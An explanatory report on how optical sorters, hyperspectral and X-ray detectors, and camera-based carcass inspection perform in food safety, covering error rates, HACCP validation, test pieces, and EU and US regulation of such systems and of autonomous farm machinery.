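Samples taken between the machines suggest that the sieves, air suction and (in two batches) a density separator removed most of the aflatoxin. In batch B, for example, aflatoxin fell from 64 to 17 ppb before the grain reached the optical sorter, which lowered it only to 14 ppb. But the sorter's rejects suggest the opposite. They made up 4.6% of the batch and averaged 489 ppb. That amounts to more aflatoxin than the samples had found in all the grain entering the sorter, which only sampling error can explain.

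The sampling problem also affects the overall result. For batch A, the aflatoxin in the cleaned grain and all the rejects added up to only 58% of what the researchers measured in the incoming maize. If the missing toxin was never in the incoming maize, cleaning reduced the level by about 40%, not the published 65%. Some of the researchers worked for Bühler, which makes the sorter, but the paper reports these discrepancies and recommends taking more samples than EU rules require.

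Smaller and cheaper sorters could help people who grow their own maize and take it to a local mill. Stasiewicz and colleagues adapted one whose circuitry costs less than $100. On 46 samples from Kenyan markets, it rejected up to 25% of the maize from contaminated samples and at most 1% from clean ones. The accepted maize had 83% less aflatoxin than the rejected maize, but this figure doesn't measure how much sorting reduced the aflatoxin level from that of the unsorted maize. The researchers had also switched off the air jet and separated the kernels by hand, so a working machine would probably do worse.

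*Spectral kernel sorting based on high-risk visual features associated with mycotoxin contamination* (2023) reports a trial that compared aflatoxin levels before and after sorting in maize from Ghanaian poultry farmers. The sorter rejected an average of 12% of each sample, and these rejects contained 46% of the aflatoxin. The number of samples below 15 ppb rose from 40 to 61 out of 76. The other 15 would still have needed another use or another treatment.

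Tests on deliberately infected maize can overstate how well a sorter works. *A Low-Cost, Portable Device for Detecting and Sorting Aflatoxin-Contaminated Maize Kernels* describes a sorter that reduced aflatoxin from 71 to 0.5 ppb in severely infected maize while rejecting only 1% of the maize. In mildly infected maize, it rejected a slightly larger share and reduced aflatoxin only from 1.2 to 0.7 ppb.

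### Foreign objects and recalls

In September 2026, Fontanini Foods of Illinois recalled 2,320 pounds of frozen pork sausage that might contain clear, hard plastic (Food Safety News, *Frozen sausage recalled after complaints of plastic in product*, 2026). About eight weeks earlier, Ukrop's Homestyle Foods had recalled nearly 23,000 pounds of baked spaghetti and chicken cobbler because of possible metal slivers (Williams, *Nearly 23,000 pounds of baked spaghetti, chicken cobbler recalled*, 2026).

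These are the weights of the suspect batches, which might contain one piece of plastic or hundreds. Recalls also leave out objects that a plant removed in time and those that customers found but never reported. Recalls show that some objects get through, but they cannot be used to calculate a miss rate.

Many foreign objects come from the processing plant itself. *Hyperspectral Imaging for Identifying Foreign Objects on Pork Belly* (Ghimpeteanu, Rajani and colleagues, 2025) lists fragments of worn guide rails, packaging, gloves, wooden pallets, non-stick coatings and blades. No single detector finds all of these.

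| Detector | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detector | Metal, including pieces inside the food | Everything else, and very small metal fragments in meat |
| X-ray | Dense objects such as metal, glass, stone and hard bone | Most plastics and wood |
| Colour camera | Objects on the surface that differ in colour from the food | Clear or food-coloured objects, and anything buried |
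| Hyperspectral camera | Objects on the surface made of a different material | Very thin or buried objects |

Clear plastic is hard to detect with three of the four methods. It does not conduct electricity, its density is close to that of meat, and the meat shows through it in a colour camera's image. Wood doesn't conduct electricity either, and it is not dense enough to stand out on an X-ray. Bone is usually dense enough for X-rays, but it is hard to detect with cameras because it lies inside the meat. *A Review of Recent Advances* describes a test in which a hyperspectral camera could distinguish bone fragments 20–30 mm long under 3 mm of chicken but not under 9 mm.

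### How well hyperspectral cameras find them

Published detection rates are high. Ghimpeteanu and colleagues cite a 2021 test on chicken that detected nearly 100% of larger objects and up to 95% of smaller pieces of plastic, wood and metal. A 2023 test on 30 types of contaminant had a recall of more than 93% and no false alarms.

For *Parameter- and Compute-Efficient Spatial–Spectral Transformer Framework for Pixel-Level Classification*, Khan, Yoon and Bhandarkar (2026) placed 5 mm squares of 12 plastics and similar materials on 52 chicken fillets. Their model labelled 99.4% of the test pixels correctly, and its recall was above 98.5% for every material. But they divided the images into training and test sets pixel by pixel, so the model had usually been trained on other pixels from the same piece of plastic. The same kind of leakage inflates scores for leaf disease. They also left out pixels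 on the edges of objects, where plastic and meat mix and errors are most likely.

The model labelled 1.4% of the meat pixels as foreign material. At that rate, a fillet that covered 100,000 pixels would have about 1,400 errors, so a line that rejected every fillet with a suspect pixel would reject all of them. A practical system needs a further rule, such as a minimum number of neighbouring suspect pixels before it rejects a fillet, and it will then miss some small objects.

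Ghimpeteanu and colleagues' system for detecting ten foreign materials in pork belly ignores any suspect area that does not contain a block of three by three pixels. Each pixel is 0.47 mm wide, so the system can miss a strand of plastic thinner than about 1.4 mm, however long it is. The researchers wanted to minimize false alarms because each one leads to a manual inspection, and they acknowledge that thin pieces remain a problem. They report that the system kept "most" of its correct detections but do not give a recall for each material.

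The complete system raised no false alarms on 183 images of clean pork, but the researchers had added some of its filtering rules after seeing which false alarms the model raised on those images. Two other sets of images provide better evidence. The system raised no false alarms on 95 images chosen because their fat resembled plastic, and one on 208 images taken at different camera temperatures. Even at one false alarm per 208 images, a line handling 10,000 pieces a day would have about 48 a day.

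Larger foreign objects are generally more dangerous. Khan and colleagues explain that the US has no universal size limit for foreign objects in poultry, but that objects of 7–25 mm are generally considered hazardous, and smaller ones may harm infants and older people. They did not test their model on objects smaller than 5 mm, on types of plastic it had not been trained on, or in the moisture and vibration of a real factory.

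### When nearly every reject is good food

Suppose a plant makes a million items, of which 100 are contaminated. Its sorter catches 99% of the contaminated items and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Good | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 rejected items are contaminated, so the precision is about 1%. Workers who open the rejects find nothing wrong with about 99 in 100, and may reasonably conclude that the machine is oversensitive. A manager can easily calculate the cost of the discarded food, but nobody at the plant will know about the one contaminated item that got through unless a customer complains.

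Raising the threshold makes the visible problem smaller and the invisible one larger. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

| Setting | Contaminated items passed | Good items rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Higher threshold | 5 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Highest threshold | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| Low threshold, then a second inspection of rejects | 2 | 100 | 49% |

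If each item is worth $2, using the higher threshold saves the plant about $18,000 but lets four more contaminated items through, and its customers bear most of that risk.

The last row shows a better way to save good food. The plant keeps the low threshold but sends the rejects through a second inspection, which also has a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The second inspection recovers nearly all the good items that were wrongly rejected and lets through only one more contaminated item. This works only if the two inspections make unrelated errors. The same camera would repeat many of its false alarms, so the second inspection should use another kind of detector or a person.

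Maize sorting has the same problem. *Single kernel aflatoxin and fumonisin contamination distribution and spectral classification* (2021) reports that 7 of 864 kernels had 20 ppb or more, and that the best model had a recall of 75% and a specificity of 83%. At those rates, a sorter would catch about five of the seven but also reject about 146 good kernels, or 17% of the grain. Millers generally consider a loss of about 5% acceptable, according to Pascale and colleagues, so they would have to raise the threshold and miss more contaminated kernels. The recall estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on so few contaminated kernels.

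The harm from aflatoxin depends on how much of it people eat over time, so a sorter that removes 80% of it does a lot of good even though it misses some contaminated kernels. But a single piece of hard plastic can break a tooth or choke someone, even if the sorter has removed 99 others.

### Hazard analysis and critical control points

Food companies manage such hazards through a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The international version comes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a standards body run by two United Nations agencies. Under its General Principles of Food Hygiene, a company:

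1. identifies the hazards and the measures that control them
2. decides which steps are critical control points, where control is essential
3. sets a validated limit for each critical point
4. monitors those points
5. decides in advance what to do when a limit is not met
6. validates the whole plan and regularly verifies that it works
7. keeps records

A plant that treats its metal detector as a critical control point might set the limit that every pack must pass through a working detector that rejects a steel ball 2 mm across. Staff would monitor this by sending the ball through at set times. If the detector missed it, they would hold all the food made since the last successful test and inspect it again. On a line making 6,000 packs an hour with hourly tests, they could have to hold 6,000 packs. More frequent tests would reduce that number.

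Codex guidelines from 2008 treat validation separately from the monitoring and verification that follow it. For validation, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, which regulates meat plants, asks for both scientific support for the method and data from the plant's own line. The pork belly study could contribute to the scientific support for a plant with a similar camera and product. The plant would still need its own data, because its lighting, belt and cuts of meat will differ from those in the study.

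Supermarkets often go beyond the law by requiring suppliers to be certified under a private standard. One of the best known is the BRCGS Global Standard for Food Safety. Issue 9, published in 2022, has detailed requirements for metal detectors, including test pieces of different metals and re-inspection of food after a failed test. For optical sorters, it mainly requires sites to follow the manufacturer's instructions for checks and record the results. Another widely used scheme, FSSC 22000, requires a risk assessment to decide whether a site needs detection equipment and what kind.

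The lighter treatment of optical sorters makes some sense because they do many different jobs, and many only remove ugly produce. But where a sorter is the main protection against plastic, the quality of the routine check depends on what the manufacturer chose to put in the manual.

### What a test piece proves

A seeded test piece is a known object that staff send down the line. It tests every step from the sensor to the reject bin, provided staff check that it landed in the bin. This check, called reject confirmation, matters because the air jet can miss an object that the software detected correctly, and a log of detections would not show the miss.

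A few successful tests are weak evidence of high recall. If a fault reduces a detector's recall for the test piece from 99% to 70%, the detector will still reject three pieces in a row 34% of the time (0.7³). Hourly tests would probably reveal such a fault within a few hours, but they would take much longer to reveal a fall to 95%. A plant needs about 300 passes without a miss to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, which it can do once as part of validation but not every hour.

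Test pieces work well for metal detectors because the signal follows simple physics. A detector that finds a 2 mm steel ball in the middle of the opening, where it is usually least sensitive, will nearly always find a 3 mm ball of the same steel. A long thin wire is a known exception because its signal depends on its orientation.

A trained model offers no such guarantee. It may recognise a 5 mm square of blue plastic every time and miss a larger piece that is clear, folded or smeared with fat. It may also respond to something found only in the test, such as a clean edge or the card that holds the piece. If the plant adds pictures from its daily tests to the training images, the model will become very good at finding the test pieces, and the tests will be an even poorer guide to how well it finds other objects.

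A reasonable routine for testing a camera system would have two parts. The plant would send a standard test piece through at fixed times to check whether the lamps, camera, software and air jet are working. It would also send through a changing set of real fragments from its own gloves, trays and belts to check whether the model still detects such material. The fragments should vary in size and position, and some should be wet or partly covered. Staff on the line should not know when the fragments are coming, and the plant has to account for each piece afterwards so that the test does not contaminate the food.

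Adding poisonous kernels to food to test a maize sorter would be unsafe, so checks have to rely more on laboratory tests of the accepted and rejected grain. The share of grain rejected is a cheap additional warning sign but a poor measure of safety. In the trials by Pearson and colleagues, the same setting rejected few kernels from clean maize and many from infected maize. A sudden fall in rejects could mean that a cleaner lot has arrived or that dust has covered a sensor.

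### Software updates and new varieties

The Codex guidelines call for revalidation after a system failure, a change in the process or new scientific information. EU hygiene law requires companies to review their HACCP procedures whenever the product, the process or any step changes. American meat plants must reassess their HACCP plans at least once a year and after any change that could affect the hazard analysis. A software update that changes which items a sorter rejects should count as a change in the process under all three, but these general rules do not specify how to test a trained model.

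A plant can check a software update by keeping a library of images from its own line, including images of seeded objects, and running the old and new versions on all of them. Suppose the old version finds 960 of 1,000 objects and the new one finds 970. The new version may have found 25 objects that the old one missed, but missed 15 that the old one found. If those 15 are all clear film, a plant that packs its food in clear film should not install the update. The plant would also need to repeat some physical tests, because stored images cannot show whether the air jet still fires at the right moment.

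Changing the crop variety can affect a sorter's performance as much as changing its software. Stasiewicz and colleagues compare earlier studies in which the best pair of wavelengths was 750 and 1,200 nanometres for yellow maize but 500 and 1,200 for white. Sorting reduced aflatoxin by about 80% in the yellow maize and by an average of 46% in the white. A mill that switched from yellow to white maize without adjusting its sorter could therefore lose much of its protection against aflatoxin while the machine appeared to run normally.

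Models do sometimes transfer well. *Multi spectral sorting based on visibly high risk kernels* (2023) tested a sorter calibrated with maize from a different country. The sorter reduced fumonisin, another mould toxin, by an average of 98%. The median share of grain rejected was 1.9%, but the range was 0% to 48%. A mill that lost nearly half of a delivery would need laboratory tests to find out whether the rejected grain was contaminated or simply looked unlike the kernels used for calibration.

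Meat plants change products more often than mills change grain. Ghimpeteanu and colleagues warn that the rules that suppress false alarms in their system may need adjusting for new products or lighting. Before a plant used the camera on marinated pork, for example, it would need to run clean pieces to count the false alarms and pieces seeded with plastic to count the misses. If it ran only clean pieces, it could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms from the marinade without learning how much more plastic the camera then misses.

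## Inspecting carcasses by camera in slaughterhouses

Meat inspectors examine each carcass and its organs to decide whether the meat is fit to eat. Some plants now also photograph the carcasses. In a large Danish trial on pigs, the camera detected faeces on about a third of the carcasses, while the inspectors detected it on about a fifth. Neither inspectors nor cameras can detect the bacteria that now make meat most dangerous.

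### What inspectors look for, and how fast

*Preliminary investigation into the development or acquisition of advanced digital post-mortem inspection* (Duffy, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the subject for the Irish government. Meat inspection began mainly to keep animals with diseases such as tuberculosis out of the food supply. Inspectors still look for signs of disease, such as abscesses, emaciation and fluid in the belly. They also look for faeces on the meat and for injuries that reveal poor conditions on the farm, such as bitten tails in pigs and footpad dermatitis in chickens (sores on the soles of the feet linked to wet litter).

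In the EU, an official veterinarian is responsible for carcass inspection, and official auxiliaries do much of it under supervision. In large Irish pig plants they work at four stations, one each for the heart and lungs, the gut, the carcass and a final check. The table gives typical Irish line speeds from Duffy and colleagues.

| Animal | Carcasses per hour | Time between carcasses |
|---|---|---|
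| Chickens | about 12,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Pigs | 200–500 | 7–18 seconds |
| Lambs | 300–400 | 9–12 seconds |
| Cattle | about 50 | 72 seconds |

Even three people sharing 12,000 chickens an hour would have less than a second for each bird.

American plants divide the work differently. Under a system introduced in 2014, a chicken plant's own workers can remove defective birds before a federal inspector sees the rest. It capped line speed at 140 birds a minute, and the government later let some plants run at 175. Line-speed rules were still on the US Department of Agriculture's agenda in July 2026, according to *Q&A*, Johnson's interview with the department's head of food safety.

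### How a camera station works

The Danish Technological Institute developed the system used in the pig trial. In *Cameras and AI to enhance the meat inspection process*, Lund, Dam and colleagues describe four towers, each with three cameras, just before the inspection platform on a line handling 428 carcasses an hour. The cameras record visible colour and near-infrared light.

*Validation of Computer Vision Systems for Detecting Meat Inspection Findings* (Alban, Lund and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes 24 images of each carcass. One model examines two images of the pelvic region, and another examines the other 22. The developers trained the first on 3,037 images of contamination and the second on 1,626. Both training sets also included randomly selected clean images.

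The Danish Technological Institute sells a version that shows each detection to an operator on a monitor, according to *Pig carcass AI vision checker*. The institute also reported that operators in a related beef project could use a touchscreen to mark false alarms and missed contamination. This provides new training images with little extra work, but operators can mark only the misses they notice.

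Chickens need more stations because both the bird and its organs pass by quickly. VetInspector, a Danish system, has four, one each for the outside of the bird, the organs, contamination and the feet (Majewski, Fagertun and colleagues, 2025, *VetInspector*).

Somebody has to decide how severe each kind of lesion must be before a bird is condemned, and that decision sets the camera's threshold. In Denmark, the food safety authority made the decision. Practice varies between countries. *Beyond human vision* (Alban, Lund and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 official veterinarians in Europe about when they would condemn a carcass. The researchers accepted a threshold once about two-thirds of the vets agreed on it.

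### Measuring contamination without a reference standard

The camera's error rates depend heavily on whose judgement counts as correct. Lund and colleagues compared the camera with the official inspectors on 71,298 pigs over 15 normal working days and calculated the rates in three ways.

| What counts as the truth | Camera: recall | Camera: specificity | Inspectors: recall | Inspectors: specificity |
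|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspectors' findings | 29% | 93% | – | – |
| The camera's findings | – | – | 30% | 97% |
| Neither (latent class model) | 31% | 97% | 20% | 99% |

Assuming the inspectors are always right, the camera raises false alarms on 7% of clean carcasses. The estimate falls to 3% under the latent class model, in which many of those alarms are correct detections of contamination the inspectors missed.

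A latent class model treats the true state of each carcass as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of agreement between two imperfect tests. Suppose a share π of one day's carcasses is contaminated. Let r be each test's recall and f its false alarm rate, with c for the camera and i for the inspectors. The share of carcasses that both flag is then

P(both flag) = π · r_c · r_i + (1 − π) · f_c · f_i

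Similar equations cover the carcasses that only one test flags and those that neither flags. If the four error rates stay the same, each day adds three independent proportions but only one new unknown, that day's π. Fifteen days therefore give 45 proportions from which to estimate 19 unknowns.

In this simple form, the model also assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors, which is doubtful because a small smear in a fold of skin is hard for both the camera and the inspectors to see. Suppose 100 carcasses are contaminated, and 50 of them have smears that neither can see. If each test finds 20 of the other 50 at random, both will flag about eight of the same carcasses. The estimated recall of each test would then be 40% (8 out of 20), when its true recall is 20% (20 out of 100). The true recall of both the camera and the inspectors could therefore be lower than published.

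Alban and colleagues report a similar analysis of 69,215 carcasses over 16 days in 2024. It probably shares data with the first analysis. The camera's recall was 31.6% (95% interval 27.6–39.1%) and the inspectors' was 22.0% (17.6–28.9%). Specificity was 97.9% for the camera and 99.3% for the inspectors.

Judging by the published counts, very roughly 15% of carcasses were contaminated. The table below shows what an hour's work on this line would look like at that rate. The last row assumes that errors are unrelated.

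| 428 carcasses, 64 of them contaminated | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 14 | 50 | 3 |
| Camera alone | 20 | 44 | 8 |
| Both together | 30 | 34 | 10 |

Using both would roughly double the number of contaminated carcasses found, but would also add about seven false alarms an hour. It would still miss more than half of the contaminated carcasses.

Some false alarms are also useful because they point to oil, which plants have to remove anyway. Among carcasses that the inspectors judged free of faeces, the camera flagged 30% of those with oil on them and 7% of the others, so it evidently flags some oil as faeces.

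The evidence comes from the system's developers and from Denmark's farming industry, which helped pay for it. But the developers had little to gain from publishing a recall of 31.6%. The trial tested the 2024 equipment, so the 2025 version, which has 18 ordinary colour cameras and produces 36 images per carcass, needs its own validation.

### Lung disease in pigs

Pleurisy is an inflammation of the membrane around the lungs, which often leaves scars on the chest wall. It is a sign to farmers of respiratory disease in their herds. In *Automated Detection of Chronic Pleurisy in Pigs*, Olsen, Lund and colleagues (2026) compared three models with inspectors on 85,413 carcasses at Denmark's largest slaughterhouse. All three models had higher recall than the inspectors but lower specificity, at about 98% compared with nearly 100%. The model that used the sharpest images did best.

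In June 2025, Denmark stopped treating healed pleurisy as relevant to official meat inspection. A camera is well suited to recording such lesions for farmers, because an error does not affect whether the meat is passed as fit to eat.

*Automated detection and scoring of pleurisy in Norwegian slaughtered pigs* (Romano, Golunova and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a robot arm photographed carcasses and software checked the images for pleurisy. The software found pleurisy in 9.80% of pigs, while official staff recorded it in 5.18%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the staff recorded only lesions longer than 15 cm, whereas the software also counted smaller ones. Two veterinarians who examined 500 of the photographs found lesions longer than 15 cm in 3.4–4.6% of them, so there is no sign that the staff were missing many of these.

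The software's recall and specificity were both above 95% when measured against the veterinarians' readings of photographs, so its results on photographs closely match a vet's. These figures do not account for lesions that were missing from the photographs because of a bad angle or a fold of tissue.

### Chickens' organs and feet

VetInspector's developers had veterinarians and supervised students grade about 3,000 carcasses, and veterinarians grade about 4,000 sets of organs. The graders often disagreed about how severe a lesion was and whether the bird was fit to eat. Duffy and colleagues report about 90% accuracy for the system, but only for cases on which the veterinarians agreed. Those cases were probably easier, so accuracy across all birds may be lower. A newer validation, which sampled about 100 flocks between May and October 2025, uses latent class models instead.

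Feet are simpler to assess. Most poultry plants still score them by hand, and an inspector usually scores 100 feet per flock, or between 0.33% and 1.7% of the birds. If 20% of the feet have sores, a random sample of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 12–28%. A camera made by the Dutch firm Meyn costs about €80,000 and scores about 99% of the feet. Scoring so many feet nearly eliminates sampling error, but any bias in the camera's scores remains, as with the lice cameras on salmon farms. An early test found poor agreement between Meyn's camera and a human expert, but a later revalidation found a strong correlation.

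Human scorers do not agree closely with one another either. In *Validation of an automated system for at-slaughter assessment of footpad dermatitis*, van Staaveren, van Langeveld and colleagues had three people and a German system, ChickenCheck, score 1,000 feet and hocks (the joint above the foot). They presented the results in June 2026, measuring agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance.

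| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The same person scoring twice (training images) | 0.78–0.98 |
| Different people, training images | 0.46–0.66 |
| Different people, full set of images | 0.33–0.47 |
| People and camera, full set of images | 0.60–0.70 |

The human scorers agreed better with the camera than with one another, perhaps because its scores fell between theirs. Each person scored consistently, so each seems to have applied a slightly different standard. A camera that applies one standard everywhere makes it easier to compare farms, even if the standard is slightly off. ChickenCheck overestimated the area of foot sores by about 2.5%, a bias that its developers can correct. However, the people scored the camera's photographs, which do not show how deep an ulcer goes.

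### Few trials on working lines

*Applications of computer vision systems for meat safety assurance in abattoirs* (Sandberg, Ghidini and colleagues, 2023) covers 62 articles, 53 of them on chickens. Most reported recall and specificity above 80%, but only three compared a camera with the official veterinarian in real time in a slaughterhouse. The Danish contamination results are far below 80%, probably in part because carcasses on a working line have many faint smears that a selected set of test images would leave out.

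*Non-Invasive Human-Free Diagnosis Methods for Assessing Pig Welfare at Abattoirs* (Ferreira, Nunes and Vieira-Pinto, 2025) reviewed 102 articles and also found no method that was both highly practical and widely used. One model for detecting pneumonia had a recall of only 81.3% for lesions under 2 cm. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in poultry processing* reports that many recent applications of deep learning have been tried only on image datasets, in laboratories or in pilot projects.

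Steam, splashes and lighting differ between plants, so domain shift is likely. *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods* argues that validation in a single plant is not enough, and Duffy and colleagues say that each new plant would have to validate VetInspector before using it. A dataset that covers several plants would help, and *Image-based assessment of tail docking and tail biting in slaughtered pigs* (2026) describes one with photographs of 15,000 pigs from Italy, Spain and the Netherlands.

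A lack of data on how well human inspectors perform also makes comparisons difficult. When Australia modernised its inspection of cattle, sheep and goats, researchers had to measure how well existing methods worked before they could judge alternatives, according to *Lessons Learned and Outcomes from Risk-Based Modernisation of Post-Mortem Inspection*.

### Bacteria that no inspector can see

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/627* (2019) identifies *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella* as the main hazards for poultry inspection to address. Birds can carry both without looking ill, and a carcass with no visible faeces can still be contaminated. Finding and removing faeces should reduce bacteria on the meat, but the Danish trial counted smears, not bacteria or illnesses, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

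Invisible hazards require other measures. Irish plants receive a *Salmonella* test result for each flock before slaughter and process infected flocks at the end of the shift to avoid contaminating clean birds. Plants also sample carcasses for laboratory tests.

Cutting and feeling organs can spread bacteria from one carcass to the next, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2241* (2025) ended the routine requirement to feel certain lymph nodes in the guts of cattle. Purely visual inspection is easier to hand over to a camera, but it provides less information. Inspectors still cut into parts of the respiratory tract to look for tuberculosis, which a camera over the line cannot do. Even when they cut, inspectors find no visible lesions in many infected cattle. *Comparative Evaluation of ELISA Tests for Bovine Tuberculosis Detection* cites a study in which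 slaughterhouse surveillance had a recall of 31.4%.

### Misses and needless condemnations

If inspectors miss faeces on a carcass, bacteria may reach someone's kitchen. A false alarm takes a few seconds of an operator's time and perhaps wastes a small piece of trimmed meat. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for flagging contamination and accept more false alarms.

When a whole carcass is condemned, a false alarm destroys good food. On a line handling 12,000 chickens an hour, a false alarm rate of 2% would condemn about 240 healthy birds an hour if no one checked the camera's decisions. Sandberg and colleagues found that systems for chickens generally had very high recall but not enough specificity, which would produce this kind of waste. Having a person re-examine flagged birds would save most of the healthy ones, but 240 an hour is one every 15 seconds, so the plant would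 need someone assigned to the job.

Errors in welfare scores don't affect food safety, but missed foot sores can hide bad conditions from the authorities, and false detections can lead them to investigate a good farm. The authorities judge flocks by averages, so a consistent bias matters more than a few errors on individual birds.

### What the law allows

EU law gives cameras a larger role in poultry plants than in other slaughterhouses. Article 25 of the 2019 regulation, *Practical arrangements for post-mortem inspection of poultry*, allows national authorities to let officials inspect only a representative sample of each flock. To qualify, the plant must have a system for detecting and separating abnormal or contaminated birds that satisfies the official veterinarian. It also needs a long record of compliance, and earlier checks on the flock must have found no serious problem. The article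 does not mention cameras, but the detection system can include them. In September 2021, the European Commission accepted the first two VetInspector stations as a tool to support inspection in Denmark.

For pigs and cattle, a camera may only assist the inspectors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/687* (2025) lists cases that also require the official veterinarian in person, including emergency slaughter and animals suspected of having a disease that could harm people.

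American law is stricter about who decides, because federal statutes require government inspectors to examine carcasses after slaughter. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the inspectors' union, that inspectors could not meet this duty merely by watching plant workers examine them. The government then put an inspector at the end of each line in the programme, which the court accepted in 2002. By the same reasoning, a camera could help an inspector or a plant's own workers, but replacing the inspector would probably require Congress to change the law.

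### Beef grading as a model for approval

The US has approved cameras for a different job in the same plants, grading beef. Grading predicts how good the meat will be to eat, mainly from marbling, the flecks of fat in the muscle. It is voluntary, and the plant pays for it. Since the mid-2000s, the Department of Agriculture has approved instruments that photograph the cut surface of the rib muscle and score its marbling.

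To be approved, an instrument must meet published performance requirements. It must give nearly the same score when it photographs the same carcass again, and its scores must closely match those of expert graders. Government graders remain in the plant to check the results and assign the official grade.

Grading is easier than inspection. For grading, the camera photographs one clean, well-lit surface, every carcass has some marbling to measure, and a wrong grade costs money but makes nobody ill. In inspection, contamination can be anywhere on the carcass, and experts may disagree about whether it is there.

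Even so, regulators could publish the pass mark before the test. Alban and colleagues propose that cameras for meat inspection be validated, show acceptable results compared with existing inspection, and have those results published in a peer-reviewed journal before pilot projects begin. Regulators would need to define "acceptable" as a number. Human performance alone would be a low standard, since a camera that found a quarter of the contaminated carcasses in the Danish trial would have outperformed the inspectors.

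### Industry, veterinarians and unions

Industry groups want EU law to give cameras a larger role in inspecting pigs and cattle. They argue that cameras do not tire, apply the same standard to every carcass and give farmers better data. The trials support most of this, particularly for pleurisy and footpads. Some companies also hope cameras will allow faster lines, and Duffy and colleagues expect this in poultry plants. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the Danish trials took place on normal production days and did not test higher speeds. A faster line would also leave people less time to act on each alarm.

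Staff shortages strengthen the case for automation. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service lost 786 employees in key inspection and veterinary roles between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *FSIS Staffing Losses Put Small Meat Processing at Risk* (Zaks, 2026). A camera that only assists an inspector does not fill a vacancy, though it may help the remaining staff find more problems. Sweden is exploring another approach, in which a plant employee streams video to a veterinarian elsewhere (Swedish Food Agency, *Remote meat control in slaughter and game handling*). This saves travel and leaves the decision with a vet, but the vet still has to watch the video.

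Veterinarians who work on these systems generally present them as tools for the official veterinarian, and this view fits the evidence best. The Danish camera and inspectors each flagged many carcasses that the other passed, so a camera alone would miss some of what the inspectors find.

Unions have mainly fought over who inspects and how fast the lines run. In 2021 a US court struck down a rule that had removed speed limits in some pork plants, after a union argued that the government had ignored workers' safety. In Cedar News' *Changes to inspection rules at food plants putting safety at risk* (2026), a union objects to a change in inspection rules that kept daily inspections for plants exporting to the US. Neither dispute was about cameras, but both are relevant if plants use cameras to justify fewer inspectors or faster lines. On the Danish figures, replacing the inspectors with the camera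 would raise recall from 22% to about 32%, while using both could raise it to about 47%.

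## European Union rules for farm machinery that uses machine learning

In the European Union, machines must meet common safety requirements before companies can sell them. A 2006 directive sets those requirements until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. The new law is the first of its kind to cover machines that work without an operator, and it has stricter rules for some machines that use machine learning. It mainly protects people near the machine, so it does little about software that misses a weed or a piece of plastic.

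### Which farm machines the regulation covers

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all the essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". A weeding robot fits this definition, but a driverless tractor may not. The regulation excludes farm tractors that fall under Regulation (EU) No 167/2013, along with parts and equipment designed for them, but it covers machinery mounted on a tractor, such as a sprayer.

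Under the tractor law, manufacturers generally need a national authority to approve each model before they sell it. According to the recitals, the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for a law, vehicles not subject to this approval fall under the Machinery Regulation. A purpose-built field robot can therefore count as machinery while an ordinary tractor with a driverless kit does not, even if both use the same cameras to detect people. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* that the tractor law does not address driverless vehicles.

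### Detecting people and supervising the machine

The regulation gives manufacturers two ways to protect people from an autonomous machine. The machine can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or it can carry sensors that detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" nearby. Farm animals count as domestic animals. The risk assessment determines whether a machine needs one or both of these protections. Few arable fields have a fence that would keep a walker out, so most field robots will depend on detection.

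Like ISO 18497, the international standard for driverless farm machines, the regulation does not set a detection rate. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the machine must come as close as possible. A manufacturer might use this provision to defend a detector that misses people in tall crops. A regulator could reply that the manufacturer must still minimise the risk, for example by making the machine slow down in such crops or keeping it out of them.

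A supervisor can monitor the machine remotely and does not have to watch it constantly. A machine that needs this supervisory function must not run while the function is off, and it must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the working area, directly or indirectly, while doing so.

These limits could be a problem for the kind of remote review Deere uses in the US, because the five still pictures its staff receive may not count as seeing the working area. Neither supervision nor Deere's phone alerts help if the machine fails to detect a person.

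### Records and tests

For an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer's technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, its data, and how the company tested and validated it. Authorities can ask for this file, but the manufacturer does not have to publish it, so a farmer may never see it.

The machine must also keep a log of each version of its safety software for five years after the upload. If it has "self-evolving behaviour", it must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. Both records serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. They would not give researchers the shared record of encounters with people that Shutske proposed in California.

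Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment needed for the tests. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running. As under ISO 18497, operators must not be able to change settings in ways that could create a hazard, and the same applies to changes the machine makes as it learns.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

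For most machines, the manufacturer assesses safety itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six higher-risk categories that need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Four of the categories are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The fifth is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the sixth is machines with such safety systems built in.

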